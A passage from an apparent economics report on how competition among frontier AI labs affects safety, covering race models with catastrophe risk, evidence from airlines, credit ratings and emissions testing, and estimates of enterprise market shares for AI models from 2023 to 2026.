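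Competition also weakens liability as a remedy for external harm. Choi and colleagues show that the right level of liability makes a monopolist release when society would want it to. With two firms, the advantage of going first can still lead both to release too soon.

### Whether firms can see each other slow down

A firm that can watch its rival for years has more options than one that decides only once or twice. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that set their speed of development at every moment, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed). Safety knowledge advances at a constant speed *g* between 0 and 1. Whenever the leading firm's capability is beyond what safety knowledge can handle, both firms risk a disaster that permanently ends their profits. A firm's profit grows at rate α as its own capability advances and shrinks at rate β as its rival's capability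 advances.

Racing here means developing flat out, and pacing means staying level with safety knowledge. What the firms do depends on how the disaster rate (a single number that summarises the risk of racing) compares with two cutoffs:

(1 − *g*)(α − β) and (1 − *g*)α

In one example, α is 2, β is 1 and *g* is 0.5, so the cutoffs for the disaster rate are 0.5 and 1. Below 0.5, the firms cannot pace together indefinitely, because either would gain by racing ahead regardless of the other's response. Above 1, racing at all times is not an equilibrium, because a leader would gain by slowing for a while even against a rival that never slows. Between 0.5 and 1, both racing and pacing are equilibria. Faster safety progress lowers both cutoffs. If *g* is 0.9, they fall to 0.1 and 0.2, so a much smaller risk makes pacing possible.

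In the middle range, a firm cannot bring about pacing by slowing down alone. Fudenberg and Koh set the disaster rate at 0.9 and give one firm a small lead. If its rival will always race, the leader earns 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit by slowing until the rival catches up, and 0.3448 by racing immediately. It therefore races, even though two level firms would both earn more by pacing. In the pacing equilibrium, a leader that is not too far ahead of safety knowledge waits for the follower, and the two then move together. The follower races until it catches up, partly because a long wait would make the leader less willing to hold back.

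Labs can also develop models internally before outsiders see them. If each firm learns of its rival's progress only after a delay, a firm can race in secret and build a lead before the other responds. For disaster rates in the middle range, firms can sustain pacing only if this delay is short enough, so Fudenberg and Koh suggest placing outside evaluators inside labs to reveal progress sooner. At higher rates, firms can sustain pacing whatever the delay, but joint racing is still a possible outcome when progress is hidden.

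In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) instead assume that stopping is permanent and that danger comes only from advancing the frontier, so the risk ends once both firms have stopped. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, competition carries the frontier at least as far as a monopolist would take it, but not past the point at which a firm level with its rival would stop if it believed the rival was about to stop too. A firm that stops at that point can count on its rival to see this and follow.

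The ceiling depends on how much a lead is worth. In one example, a parameter γ sets how strongly a firm's market share responds to being ahead. With the other parameters set as in Fudenberg and Koh's charts, the frontier stops at about 1.0 on the model's scale when γ is 0, meaning a lead wins no extra share, and at about 3.5 when γ is 1.

If news of a rival's stop arrives too slowly, there are equilibria in which neither firm ever stops and disaster is certain. With faster news, both firms eventually stop, but each would rather stop second, so the frontier can overshoot the ceiling. The outcome also depends on how much each firm trusts its rival to be rational, rather than fearing that it will never stop. With too little trust, the firms always race to disaster. With moderate trust, faster detection can at first make the outcome worse, because it makes waiting for the other firm to stop more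 attractive than stopping first.

Armstrong and colleagues find that information usually makes a race more dangerous, whereas Fudenberg and Koh mostly find the opposite. Their results differ because of what firms learn and whether they can respond. In a one-off contest, a leader who learns that a rival is close must give up precautions to stay ahead, but in a continuing contest, a firm that can see its rival slow down can slow down too without falling behind. Labs can learn a lot from public benchmarks about how close their rivals' released models are, but much less about how fast those rivals are developing the next ones.

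### Why three labs take 18 months instead of 69

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, estimates how much faster labs develop AI because they compete. In the model, three labs pass through a takeoff period, from AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses what share of its computing power to use for capability research throughout the period. Safety research gets a fixed 5 percent, and the rest serves customers. A catastrophe at any lab wipes out what all three stand to gain. In Gan's baseline, slower progress lowers the risk of catastrophe because safety knowledge has more time to build up before the most dangerous stages.

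The labs also compete for a commercial prize worth half of the total value at stake. In Gan's baseline, a lab that arrives a year ahead of two tied rivals has a 55 percent chance of winning it, compared with one in three if all three arrive together.

A lab accepts another month of delay only if the delay removes enough risk, and Gan calls the required reduction a hurdle. It is a percentage of cumulative hazard, the monthly danger added up over the takeoff period. Under a common rule that sets the same research share for every lab, the hurdle is the monthly discount rate *r*, or 0.25 percent. The prize does not affect it, because one of the labs will win the prize at any common speed. For a lab that sets its own pace among *N* labs, the hurdle is

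*N* × [*r* + κ(*N* − 1)π/*N*] = 3 × (0.25 + 2.5) ≈ 8.3 percent

Here κ measures how much arriving early improves a lab's odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of the value at stake. The 2.5 is the value of the better odds that a month's head start gives a lab. The factor of three arises because each lab's research produces a third of the shared danger, so a lab that slows down alone gets only a third of the benefit it would get if all three slowed.

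| Case | Hurdle (% a month) | Research share | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racing | 8.3 | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Racing, but each lab counts its own hazard in full | 2.75 | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| Racing, but arriving early does not help win the prize | 0.75 | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.25 | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The 37 months come from applying Gan's formula for arrival dates to the research share in that row. Reaching 69 months under the common rule would require the labs to almost stop capability research. If the rule could delay arrival by no more than 12 months, the chance of catastrophe would fall only to 47 percent.

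The common rule lowers the chance of catastrophe by 69 percentage points. The contest for the prize explains 91 percent of this gap if Gan removes it first, but 39 percent if Gan first makes each lab count its own hazard in full. The average is 65 percent. Removing the contest first lowers the chance from 75 to 12 percent, while making each lab count its own hazard first lowers it to 33 percent. The order matters because the contest and the shared hazard multiply each other. The shared hazard triples the 2.5 that the contest adds to the hurdle, so removing either one also removes much of the other's effect.

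Several of the baseline figures are assumptions. The 18 months, the 75 percent and the three labs come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumed that racing labs put half of their computing power into capability research, and chose κ to fit. The model therefore takes the 18-month takeoff and the 75 percent chance of catastrophe as given and calculates how a common rule would change them.

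With an assumed 25 percent chance of catastrophe, the common rule lowers the risk to 3.8 percent, and takeoff under the rule lasts about 48 months by Gan's formula. Removing the contest then closes 69 percent of the gap if it is removed first and 20 percent if it is removed second. The average is 44 percent, so the shared hazard now explains more of the gap than the contest does. If the assumed chance of catastrophe is below about 11.8 percent, no value of κ leads racing labs to put half of their computing power into research. Gan cites surveys in which the median AI researcher puts the risk at 5 to 10 percent, though a takeoff at full speed would presumably be more dangerous than the future those researchers had in mind.

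One lab's restraint has much less effect than a common rule. If a single lab adopts the common rule's research share, its two rivals cut theirs only from 50 to 35 percent. The chance of catastrophe falls to 57 percent, and this drop is 27 percent as large as the one achieved when the rule binds all three labs. The size of the prize determines whether rivals respond to a small slowdown by slowing down or speeding up. Gan also applies the model to the White House Accord of September 2026, a voluntary safety agreement that sets no limit on speed.

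Each lab in Gan's model keeps the same research share throughout, so it cannot speed up after falling behind or relax once it is ahead. This seriously limits the model's usefulness for studying turnover.

### The number of rivals, the closeness of the race and changes of lead

Rank turnover in frontier AI involves several labs, small gaps between them and frequent changes of lead. Of these features, the models cover the number of labs most fully, and in most of them more labs make a race more dangerous. In Gan's baseline, the chance of catastrophe is 53 percent with two labs, 75 percent with three and 81 percent with four. The baseline assumes that when all labs devote the same share to research, the industry's total hazard does not depend on how many labs there are. If each lab adds its own hazard instead, labs may put a smaller share into research as their number grows, but total risk still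 rises in every case Gan calculated, up to five labs. These results have little bearing on turnover among the leading labs, because their number hardly changes when they trade places.

The models differ on how a close rival affects the leader. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a close rival forces the leader to give up precautions. In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing equilibrium, a close rival can catch up quickly, so the leader loses less by waiting. A follower may also be more dangerous when it is far behind. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that people playing a simplified race leaned more towards the unsafe option when they were behind, and also reacted to their opponent's last move.

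*Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) describes a game of this kind, taken from work by Domingos and Han. In each round, a player moves forward by 1 with the safe option or by 1.5 with the unsafe one. A race lasts nine rounds on average. At the end, a player may lose everything, and the risk depends on how often that player chose the unsafe option. Only the player who took the risk bears the loss, so results from such a game may not apply to a catastrophe that ruins every lab.

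None of these models isolates the effect of how often the lead changes. Armstrong and colleagues' race ends with its first winner, and Choi and colleagues' market lasts only two periods. Gan's racing labs all choose the same research share and arrive at the same time. Fudenberg and Koh come closest. In one equilibrium of their model, two firms take turns at risky development, and both earn more than they would by pacing. But they do not test how the length of the turns affects the chance of disaster.

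The models show how the value of a lead affects racing. In Gan's model, halving κ lengthens the takeoff period to 29 months and lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 49 percent, while doubling it raises the chance to 81 percent. Gan notes that a moderate κ could describe a market where customers can switch to an AI model released later. If the lead changes often because rivals soon win customers back, being first is worth little and labs have less reason to race. But the lead could also change often because customers respond strongly to small differences in capability. This corresponds to a high γ in *Racing to Ruin* and gives labs more reason to race.

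It is unclear whether short leads make labs take fewer risks overall. Suppose that being ahead is worth an extra $100 million a month. Ignoring discounting, a 40-month lead is worth $4 billion and a four-month lead is worth $400 million. With the shorter leads, a lab has a tenth as much to gain by skipping tests before any one release, but it faces that temptation ten times as often, and each hurried release brings its own risk. A lab that expects to lose its customers soon also has less reason to take care, because it has less future business to protect.

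## Airlines, credit ratings and vehicle emissions tests

Researchers who model AI races have to assume the size of the risk, since there has been no series of AI catastrophes to learn from. Some older industries have long records of failures or inspections. Airlines, credit-rating agencies and garages that test cars for pollution do work whose quality is hard to judge from outside, and economists have found a way to measure it in each case.

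### Airlines

Airlines were the standard example of a contestable market. In 1978 the United States ended most government control of fares and routes but left the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in charge of safety. Critics soon argued that price competition was making flying more dangerous. McKenzie's *Making Sense of the Airline Safety Debate* quotes several of them, including the lawyer Paul Stephen Dempsey, who blamed the financial strain of intense price competition.

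Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, tested whether airlines under financial strain have more accidents, using records of 35 large US passenger airlines from 1957 to 1986. Rose compared each airline's accidents with its operating margin in the previous year, so that the cost of an accident could not distort the figure. The operating margin is profit before interest and tax as a share of revenue. Accidents are rare, at about 1.3 per airline per year, and Rose used a standard model for counting rare events:

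expected accidents = departures × exp(*a* + *b* × last year's margin + other factors)

The other factors include average flight length, flying experience, the share of international flights and a separate adjustment for each year. Rose estimated *b* at about −0.97. An airline whose margin rose by 7.6 percentage points, a typical variation in the data, could expect 7.4 percent fewer accidents, or 3.17 per million departures instead of 3.42. The estimate is imprecise, with a standard error more than half its size, but it became larger and more precise when Rose compared each airline only with its own record in other years. That counts against the explanation that some airlines simply have good managers who achieve both profits and safety.

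The link was strongest for small airlines, and Rose found no clear effect for large ones. The accident data were too sparse to confirm this difference, so Rose also examined incidents, which are hazards that stop short of an accident. At small airlines, each extra percentage point of margin was associated with 4 to 8 percent fewer reported incidents. Rose suggests that large airlines may differ because the FAA constrains them more tightly or because they can raise money more easily.

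This fits the reputation condition, under which a firm takes more care when it has more profit to lose. It also fits two other explanations that Rose could not rule out. An airline short of cash may put off maintenance, and one close to bankruptcy may take more risks because its creditors would bear much of the loss. The difference matters for AI because a lab short of money might cut safety spending even if no customer would leave over it.

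The data show no rise in accident risk after airline deregulation in 1978. In one version of Rose's model, the accident rate fell by about 7 percent a year over the whole period. In a separate survey of the debate, Rose explains that people had expected risk to rise because airlines had competed on service when regulators suppressed price competition, and safety might have been part of that service. But the model's yearly adjustments combine the effects of competition with those of better aircraft and air traffic control, so competition could have slowed the improvement without reversing it. Airlines also still had to meet FAA standards or risk a penalty. The record therefore shows that fiercer competition can coexist with improving safety when a regulator sets a minimum, but it is little evidence of what would have happened without one.

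A later study complicates the link with profits. The BYU News article *BYU study finds unexplored link between airlines' profitability and their accident rates* describes Madsen's analysis of 133 US airlines from 1990 to 2007. Airlines were safest when their finances were either much better or much worse than in the recent past. Each 10 percent deviation from an airline's profit goal was associated with a 7 percent lower chance of an accident. This may be because managers who are close to a target cut safety spending to reach it. If so, a narrow gap may tempt managers to cut safety spending more than a large loss does, which would be worrying for labs that are nearly level with one another.

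Passengers seem to have little direct influence on airline safety. In a chapter on competition and airline safety, Savage finds that airlines rarely compete openly on safety and that mainstream carriers differ little in how safe they are.

### Credit ratings

A credit rating is an agency's judgement of how likely a borrower is to repay its debts. The borrower usually pays for the rating, while investors use it for free. Borrowers want high ratings and investors want accurate ones, so an agency that depends on borrowers' fees has a reason to rate them too highly, though the need to protect its reputation with investors can discourage this.

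Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P) long dominated the American credit rating market. Fitch, founded in 1913, remained much smaller until it expanded and bought competitors in the 1990s and in 2000. In the median industry, it issued fewer than one in ten bond ratings in 1997 and about a third by 2007. Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, used differences in Fitch's growth across industries to study the effect of competition. They examined Moody's and S&P's ratings of American companies between 1995 and 2006, controlling for lasting differences between industries and for changes that affected every industry in the same year.

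The incumbents gave higher ratings where Fitch gained market share. When Fitch's share was 14 percentage points (one standard deviation) higher, the average company's rating was 0.19 of a step higher, as if about one company in five had moved up a step. The estimate fell to about one in nine when Becker and Milbourn compared each company with itself over time, and to one in 17 for ratings of individual bonds.

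Ratings also became worse at predicting default. In one version of the test, companies that S&P rated as speculative were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as those it rated as safer investments where Fitch's share was low, but only 2.2 times as likely where it was high. Becker and Milbourn think the most likely explanation is that competition reduced the future profits that had made a good reputation worth protecting. Feedback is also slow, since agencies first rate many bonds 10 or even 20 years before maturity.

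The main doubt is whether Fitch caused the change or grew in industries where ratings were about to rise anyway. Becker and Milbourn found that Fitch's share of an industry was unrelated to the industry's borrowing or profitability. But *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (Bae, Kang and Wang, 2015) found no relation between Fitch's share and ratings after controlling for unobserved industry effects. Becker and Milbourn had already allowed for lasting differences between industries, so the dispute is presumably about differences that change over time.

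Evidence from other countries gives Becker and Milbourn some support. Hung, Kraft and colleagues (2019), in *Market Power and Credit Rating Standards*, studied 27 developed markets from 1994 to 2016 and found that ratings became stricter after the big agencies gained market share. Their best test comes from Japan, where a local agency won recognition from the US securities regulator in 2007 under a new American law. The global agencies lost market share in Japan, and their ratings of Japanese companies became more generous than their ratings of other companies in the region. However, Hung and colleagues measure strictness rather than accuracy, and a dominant agency could be too strict because investors punish it for overly optimistic ratings but not for overly pessimistic ones.

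One rating agency's setback is a closer parallel to a lab that has lost its lead. In *Reputation and competition in the credit ratings market*, Baghai and Becker examine what S&P did after a procedural mistake shut it out of much of the market for rating commercial mortgage securities for more than a year. Several agencies often rate the same security, so Baghai and Becker could compare S&P's ratings directly with its competitors'. S&P's ratings were no more generous than theirs before the setback but became more generous afterwards, particularly on large deals and for important clients. S&P then recovered part of its business. Although it had lost business because of a mistake, it responded by easing its standards, because the customers it needed wanted higher ratings.

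More competition does not always lower the quality of ratings. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality?* reports that S&P and Moody's rated governments more generously after Fitch gained share, but more strictly after a smaller rival, DBRS, did. Becker and Milbourn cite a study by Doherty, Kartasheva and Phillips in which ratings of insurers improved when S&P began to compete with the sole incumbent, and one by Hong and Kacperczyk in which competition improved the work of stock analysts. Competition is more likely to reward accuracy in analysts' forecasts because the investors who use them pay for them indirectly and soon learn whether they were right.

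### Vehicle emissions tests

Emissions tests are an extreme case, because the paying customer often wants a lenient test. New York State requires cars to pass a pollution test and licenses private garages to carry it out at a fixed price. A garage that fails a car risks losing the owner's repair business, which can be worth thousands of dollars a year. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) found that owners whose cars had failed were 11 percent less likely to return to the same garage the following year.

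Bennett and colleagues analysed 28 million tests at 11,423 garages between 2007 and 2010. They counted each garage's rivals within 0.2 miles, about two city blocks, and controlled for the car's model, age, mileage and neighbourhood. Each extra rival raised the pass rate by about 0.09 percentage points. Because only 7 percent of cars fail, this means that roughly one in every hundred cars that would otherwise have failed passed instead. The first rival seems to have about three times the average effect. They estimate that local competition let through at least 39,000 cars over the four years.

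Garages that tested only their own organisation's vehicles, and so had no customers to lose, did not become more lenient when there were more garages nearby. An extra rival raised the pass rate of cars from 1996 to 2000 by 0.25 percentage points but had almost no effect on newer cars, a difference that is hard to explain without cheating. A mechanic can erase a car's stored fault codes before a test, but this also resets some of the car's self-checks. The rules allowed two incomplete self-checks on the older cars and only one on newer cars, so erasing the codes was an easier way to get the older cars through.

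New garages responded to rivals much more strongly than established ones did. About three-quarters of the new garages closed within two years, so they had little future business to protect and needed customers urgently. Their high risk of closing resembles a high chance of displacement in the reputation condition.

The effect persisted despite official inspections. New York carried out nearly 7,000 open and undercover audits in 2010, including at least one at every garage, and withdrew or suspended 175 licences. Bennett and colleagues acknowledge they cannot prove causation, because garages choose where to open and might cluster in places that differ in other ways.

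*Competition Makes Inspectors More Lenient* (Habte and Holm, 2022) addresses this problem and finds the same pattern in 22.5 million Swedish roadworthiness tests from 2010 to 2015. It uses instrumental variables, a method that tries to isolate changes in competition unrelated to the stations' own leniency. Sweden had also removed two of the likely causes of cheating in New York, since Swedish stations are barred from repairing cars and can compete on price (Habte, 2018, *Essays on competition and consumer choice*). The regulator visits stations and checks their results for suspicious patterns. Stations with more competition were still more lenient. They also stayed open longer, so competition improved a service that customers could see and wanted but weakened one that protected other people.

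### How far the comparisons carry over to AI

| Industry | Who can judge the quality | Who bears the harm | Outside inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airlines | Passengers cannot see maintenance, but accidents are public | Mainly passengers and crew | FAA standards and inspections |
| Credit ratings | Investors, slowly, as borrowers default | Investors who rely on the rating | Official recognition of agencies |
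| Emissions tests | The car owner knows the result, but often not whether it is honest | People who breathe the air | State audits of garages |
| Frontier AI | Customers see capability and everyday faults, but little of the safety testing | Customers and outsiders | Nothing as routine as the FAA's inspections |

Credit ratings are the closest match in market structure. A few well-known firms dominate, and Fitch's rise was mostly a shift of share to an existing firm, much like the changes of rank among AI labs. Feedback on quality is slow in both industries. But borrowers want inflated ratings, whereas most businesses that buy AI models do not want unsafe ones. These buyers may not care about tests that protect strangers, which weakens a lab's incentive to run those tests but does not create demand for skipping them.

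Some AI customers do resemble the car owners, because they notice when a model's safeguards block a request and can take the same request to another lab. Competition could therefore directly reward labs for weakening these safeguards, and the people harmed may have no dealings with either lab. Safety tests that customers never notice create this pressure only if they delay a release. Unlike frontier AI, the New York market has thousands of small garages, fixed prices and a legal definition of failure, whereas an AI lab that weakens its safeguards may violate only its own policy.

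A serious failure at an airline or an AI lab can hurt its own customers, so customers' interests should be a better protection than they are in emissions testing. The comparison between airlines and AI labs fails mainly because aviation accidents are counted publicly. They involve death, serious injury or major damage to an aircraft, so they are hard to hide, and anyone can compare airlines by their accidents per departure. There is no complete public count of AI accidents and no obvious equivalent of departures for calculating a rate.

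Even with such good records, the effect of profits on airline safety was hard to find. Earlier studies, which covered fewer years, had detected little. Rose's main data set contains 726 airline-years, and four frontier labs would need about 180 years to produce as many. A study of AI labs that found no link between competition and accidents would therefore prove very little.

Reports of near misses would provide more data, but they can mislead. Rose warns that safety-conscious airlines may report a larger share of their incidents. International flights had at most 5 percent of the reported incidents Rose would have expected on similar domestic flights, probably in part because the FAA was less likely to detect unreported ones. If AI labs disclose their own incidents, the lab that looks hardest for problems could likewise appear the most dangerous.

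## How the enterprise market for AI models changed hands, 2023 to 2026

Several organisations estimate which AI labs businesses pay. Many of their figures cover spending on APIs (application programming interfaces), which let a company's software send requests to a lab's model. The lab usually charges for each token the model reads or writes. The longest series comes from Menlo Ventures, an American venture-capital firm that has published a yearly report on business buyers since 2023. Menlo invests in Anthropic and discloses this in its reports.

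### A new leader and fewer small suppliers

Menlo Ventures' *2025: The State of Generative AI in the Enterprise* (Tully, Redfern and colleagues, 2025) estimated that Anthropic's share of enterprise API spending had risen from 12 percent in 2023 to 40 percent in 2025, while OpenAI's had fallen from 50 percent to 27 percent. Menlo's *2026: The State of Enterprise AI* (2026) put Anthropic's share at 55 percent by September 2026. The row for other suppliers is the remainder after subtracting the three labs' shares.

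| Share of enterprise API spending (%) | 2023 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 12 | 40 | 55 |
| OpenAI | 50 | 27 | 31 |
| Google | 7 | 21 | 9 |
| All other suppliers | 31 | 12 | 5 |
| Sum of the three labs' squared shares | 2,690 | 2,770 | 4,070 |

With the other suppliers treated as one firm, Hymer and Pashigian's turnover index is 28 + 23 + 14 + 19 = 84 for 2023 to 2025, and 15 + 4 + 12 + 7 = 38 for the following year. Half the index is the share of the market that changed hands, which was 42 percent over the first two years and 19 percent in the year after. Both percentages are minimums, because the grouping leaves out any shifts among the smaller suppliers.

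The lead changed only once despite all this movement. Menlo's November 2024 report, quoted in Willison (2024), still showed OpenAI ahead of Anthropic by 34 percent to 24 percent, so Anthropic took the lead within the following year. That was fast compared with the Japanese industries Sutton studied, where most runners-up failed to pass the leader within 15 years. But Anthropic then widened its lead, with Sutton's gap between the square roots of the top two shares, before any scaling, growing from 0.11 in 2025 to 0.18 in 2026.

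The market also became more concentrated, at least in the last year. The sum of squared market shares was 4,070 in 2026, equivalent to about two and a half firms of equal size, compared with about three and a half in 2025. The direction of change from 2023 to 2025 is less certain. The three labs' sum rose slightly, but smaller suppliers held 31 percent of the market in 2023, and if one of them had a large part of that, the sum for the whole market could have fallen. The smaller suppliers lost 26 percentage points over the three years, more than OpenAI's 19. The leading labs traded places while the firms outside the group lost most of their market share, the opposite of what free entry would produce.

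### How much depends on who is counting

Menlo estimates spending from surveys rather than observing it directly. Tully and colleagues explain that buyers report what share of their AI workloads runs on each model. Menlo weights the answers by the size of each buyer's operation and compares the results with published financial figures. The 2025 report used 495 American respondents. SaaStr's *AI Spend Hit $177 Billion This Year* (2026) says that the roughly 400 buyers in the 2026 survey control more than $4 billion of AI spending. That is only about 2 percent of the $177 billion Menlo estimates for all enterprises.

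*2025 Mid-Year LLM Market Update* (Menlo Ventures, 2025) gave Anthropic 32 percent of usage, OpenAI 25 and Google 20. These figures are easy to confuse with the spending series. Adding them to that series would suggest that Anthropic gained eight points in about five months, but some of that difference may come from the change of measure. The spending series may already mix the two measures at its start, since both the usage report and the later spending report give OpenAI 50 percent for 2023.

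Menlo's definition of the API market in its mid-2025 update also excluded products that the labs sell directly, such as Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code. Menlo estimates that sales of the labs' own coding agents grew from $1 billion to $24 billion between 2025 and 2026. If the definition has not changed, the shares in the table exclude those sales.

*Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race* (Wang, Kahl and Xu, 2026), a survey of 100 executives by the venture-capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, put OpenAI's share of spending at about 56 percent, roughly twice Menlo's estimate of December 2025. Andreessen Horowitz has invested in OpenAI. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI still leads enterprise AI, but Anthropic is gaining fast*, the same executives expected OpenAI to have 53 percent in 2026, with Anthropic and Google at 18 percent each.

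The two surveys' samples differ enough to explain much of the gap between their results, although each firm's survey ranked its own investment first, which is a reason to suspect both. Wang and colleagues surveyed companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue and left out startups that make AI coding tools. Menlo has included startups' applications in its weighting, and it gave Anthropic 54 percent of the coding market in 2025, against 21 percent for OpenAI. Leaving out coding startups therefore raises OpenAI's share relative to Anthropic's. Wang and colleagues also found Anthropic gaining faster than any other frontier lab, so the two firms disagree more about the size of the shares than about how they are changing.

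Payment records don't depend on buyers' answers, but they have gaps. Ramp, which handles card and bill payments for businesses, counts how many of its American customers pay each lab. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) reports that 44.8 percent paid Anthropic in October 2026 and 40.6 percent paid OpenAI. The count gives a business that buys one subscription the same weight as one that spends millions, and it misses large enterprises that use other payment systems.

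OpenRouter, a marketplace in which Menlo has also invested, lets developers use models from nearly every lab through one connection. Marshall (2026) reports in *69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary* that spending on OpenAI's models there passed spending on Anthropic's in the week of 7 September 2026, for the first time since February 2024. Menlo was conducting its survey that month and found Anthropic 24 points ahead. On 30 November, Google's models took their first daily spending lead of 2026 over Anthropic's, according to EconoTimes' *Google Models Take First 2026 Spending Lead Over Anthropic on OpenRouter* (2026), but one day is too short to establish a change of rank.

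The ranking of labs on OpenRouter also depends on whether one counts spending or tokens. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) found that Anthropic, Google and xAI each led in tokens at some point in 2025, while OpenAI never passed Anthropic in weekly spending that year. Cheap models can be heavily used and still earn little. In Menlo's 2026 figures, open-source models, which anyone can download and run, account for 19 percent of enterprise usage but only 4 percent of spending.

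| Source | What it counts | Date | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Menlo Ventures | API spending by enterprises | September 2026 | Anthropic 55%, OpenAI 31%, Google 9% |
| Wang and colleagues | Spending on models by 100 very large companies | January 2026 | OpenAI about 56% |
| Kharazian | Ramp customers that pay each lab | October 2026 | Anthropic 44.8%, OpenAI 40.6% |
| Marshall | Weekly spending on OpenRouter | September 2026 | OpenAI ahead of Anthropic |
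| EconoTimes | Daily spending on OpenRouter | 30 November 2026 | Google ahead of Anthropic |

The surveys themselves probably produce some of the apparent changes in rank. Marshall describes a monthly survey in which the news site VentureBeat asks companies which platform they mainly use to run AI agents. Microsoft led in the spring, Anthropic in June, Microsoft again in July and OpenAI in August, and Marshall notes that the leader changed as the sample changed. Ogur's point about chance applies here, because with about 160 usable answers, the leader can change every month even if no company has changed its supplier.

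Enough independent sources show Anthropic's rise between 2023 and early 2026 to make it credible, but too few confirm its size. Menlo's 55 percent is best read as an estimate for buyers who do a lot of coding. Since September 2026, the more frequent measures suggest that OpenAI has been recovering ground. In October, Ramp's customers increased their spending on OpenAI tokens by 2.1 percent and on Anthropic tokens by 0.5 percent.

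### Most customers of one leading lab also pay the other

Ramp's figures also give a minimum for multihoming, or paying more than one supplier. In October 2026, 44.8 percent of its customers paid one of the two leading labs and 40.6 percent paid the other, but only 56.8 percent paid any AI supplier. The two labs' shares add up to 85.4 percent, so at least 28.6 percent of customers paid both. The true figure is higher if some customers paid only a third supplier.

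It follows that at least 64 percent of Anthropic's customers on Ramp also pay OpenAI, and at least 70 percent of OpenAI's customers also pay Anthropic. No more than 12 percent of businesses pay OpenAI without paying Anthropic. When the two labs trade places in the ranking, most of each lab's customers are already paying both.

A company that pays for a lab's products may not rely mainly on them. In VentureBeat's August survey, 69 percent of the 75 companies that used OpenAI's agent platform called it their main one, compared with 38 percent of the 45 that used Anthropic's. Demirer and colleagues found that the share of firms using more than one model rose from about 25 to 50 percent between mid-2023 and mid-2025, but most of these firms still sent more than 90 percent of their usage to a single model. They interpret this as experimentation. The firm-level records appear to come from Microsoft's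 Azure cloud service, where only OpenAI's models were widely used, so many of these firms may have been choosing among one lab's products.

Larger companies seem to spread their work across more models. In the survey by Wang and colleagues, 81 percent used at least three model families in testing or production, up from 68 percent less than a year earlier. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) found a similar pattern among individuals. Of the 170 active chat assistant users it surveyed, a small and technically minded group, 82.4 percent used two or more assistants. The least satisfied Claude users tended to use the most other assistants, possibly because they were looking for a replacement.

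Hörner's argument about reputation depends on easy switching, so a second supplier that a customer already uses matters even if it gets only a tenth of the work. Customers can also punish a lab by gradually sending it less work without closing their accounts, which a count of paying customers would not show.

A few customers could take away most of a lab's revenue by leaving. Kharazian reports that 1 percent of businesses provide 80 percent of OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue from Ramp's customers. The typical business in that top 1 percent spends $10,200 per employee per month on AI, compared with $16.32 for the median firm. Most of the heavy spenders are technology, finance and technical-services companies with venture-capital backing, so their decisions may well be correlated.

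### Whether a new model takes rivals' customers

Economists disagree about how often one lab's release takes business from another. Fradkin (2025), in *Demand for LLMs*, an early study of OpenRouter, found that some releases mainly attracted new users while others replaced competing models. The later paper by Demirer and colleagues found that Anthropic's Sonnet models took usage mostly from earlier Sonnet models, and that successful releases by Google and xAI caused no immediate loss to other labs. MIT FutureTech's *What Model Releases Do and Don’t Tell Us*, which summarises a workshop where Fradkin presented this work, concludes that new models rarely draw demand from other labs' customers.

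Similarly, in Menlo's mid-2025 survey, 66 percent of respondents had upgraded to a newer model from the same supplier over the previous year, 23 percent had not changed models, and only 11 percent had switched suppliers. *State of AI* (2026), another study of OpenRouter, describes early groups of users who stay with a model through its updates because switching has become difficult for them.

By contrast, *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) attributes most of an ageing model's decline to rival labs. The study followed individual versions on OpenRouter from February 2024 to October 2026, where a version is a particular trained model sold under a particular name. The median frontier version lost half its share of revenue within 12 weeks of its launch period and kept only about 4 percent after a year.

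To find out which models took the lost share, the paper assumes that versions more than six months old stay as attractive as before if their prices have not changed. A fall in their combined share must then mean that the alternatives became more attractive, and the paper assigns the fall to whichever models gained. By this method, rivals' newer versions took 84 percent of the share lost in the first year and the lab's own newer versions took 14 percent. Price changes explained almost none of the loss. This supports Weiss's explanation of unstable market shares over the one based on price-cutting.

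The 84 percent figure is less certain than the decline itself because it depends on the assumption that a lab's new version draws from the lab's older versions and from rivals' versions in proportion to their shares. When Zhang and colleagues relax this assumption, the lab's own successors account for 36 percent of the decline and rivals for 79 percent (the two add up to more than 100 because another term is negative). If the comparison group contains only versions at least a year old, the rivals' part drops to 53 percent. The timing of releases doesn't settle the question either, since an incumbent's share fell by about 23 percent in the four weeks after a comparable rival release and by about 21 percent in the rare four-week periods without one.

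In the best-known case, the lab lost little business to its rivals. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had more than 80 percent of paid revenue on OpenRouter in early 2025 and lost three-quarters of that share within four weeks after Anthropic released its own next model.

Still, the two findings are probably compatible, because Zhang and colleagues measure shares over a year and Demirer and colleagues look at usage around each release. For example, two labs might each sell $50 million a year in a market that then doubles to $200 million. If the second lab wins $75 million of the new business and the first wins $25 million, the first lab's share falls from 50 to 37.5 percent. On the turnover index, an eighth of the market has changed hands, even though no customer has left and the first lab's sales have risen by half.

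Zhang and colleagues also estimate how strongly buyers respond to capability. In their model a version whose quality is fixed loses share at the rate

θ(1 − *s*)*g*

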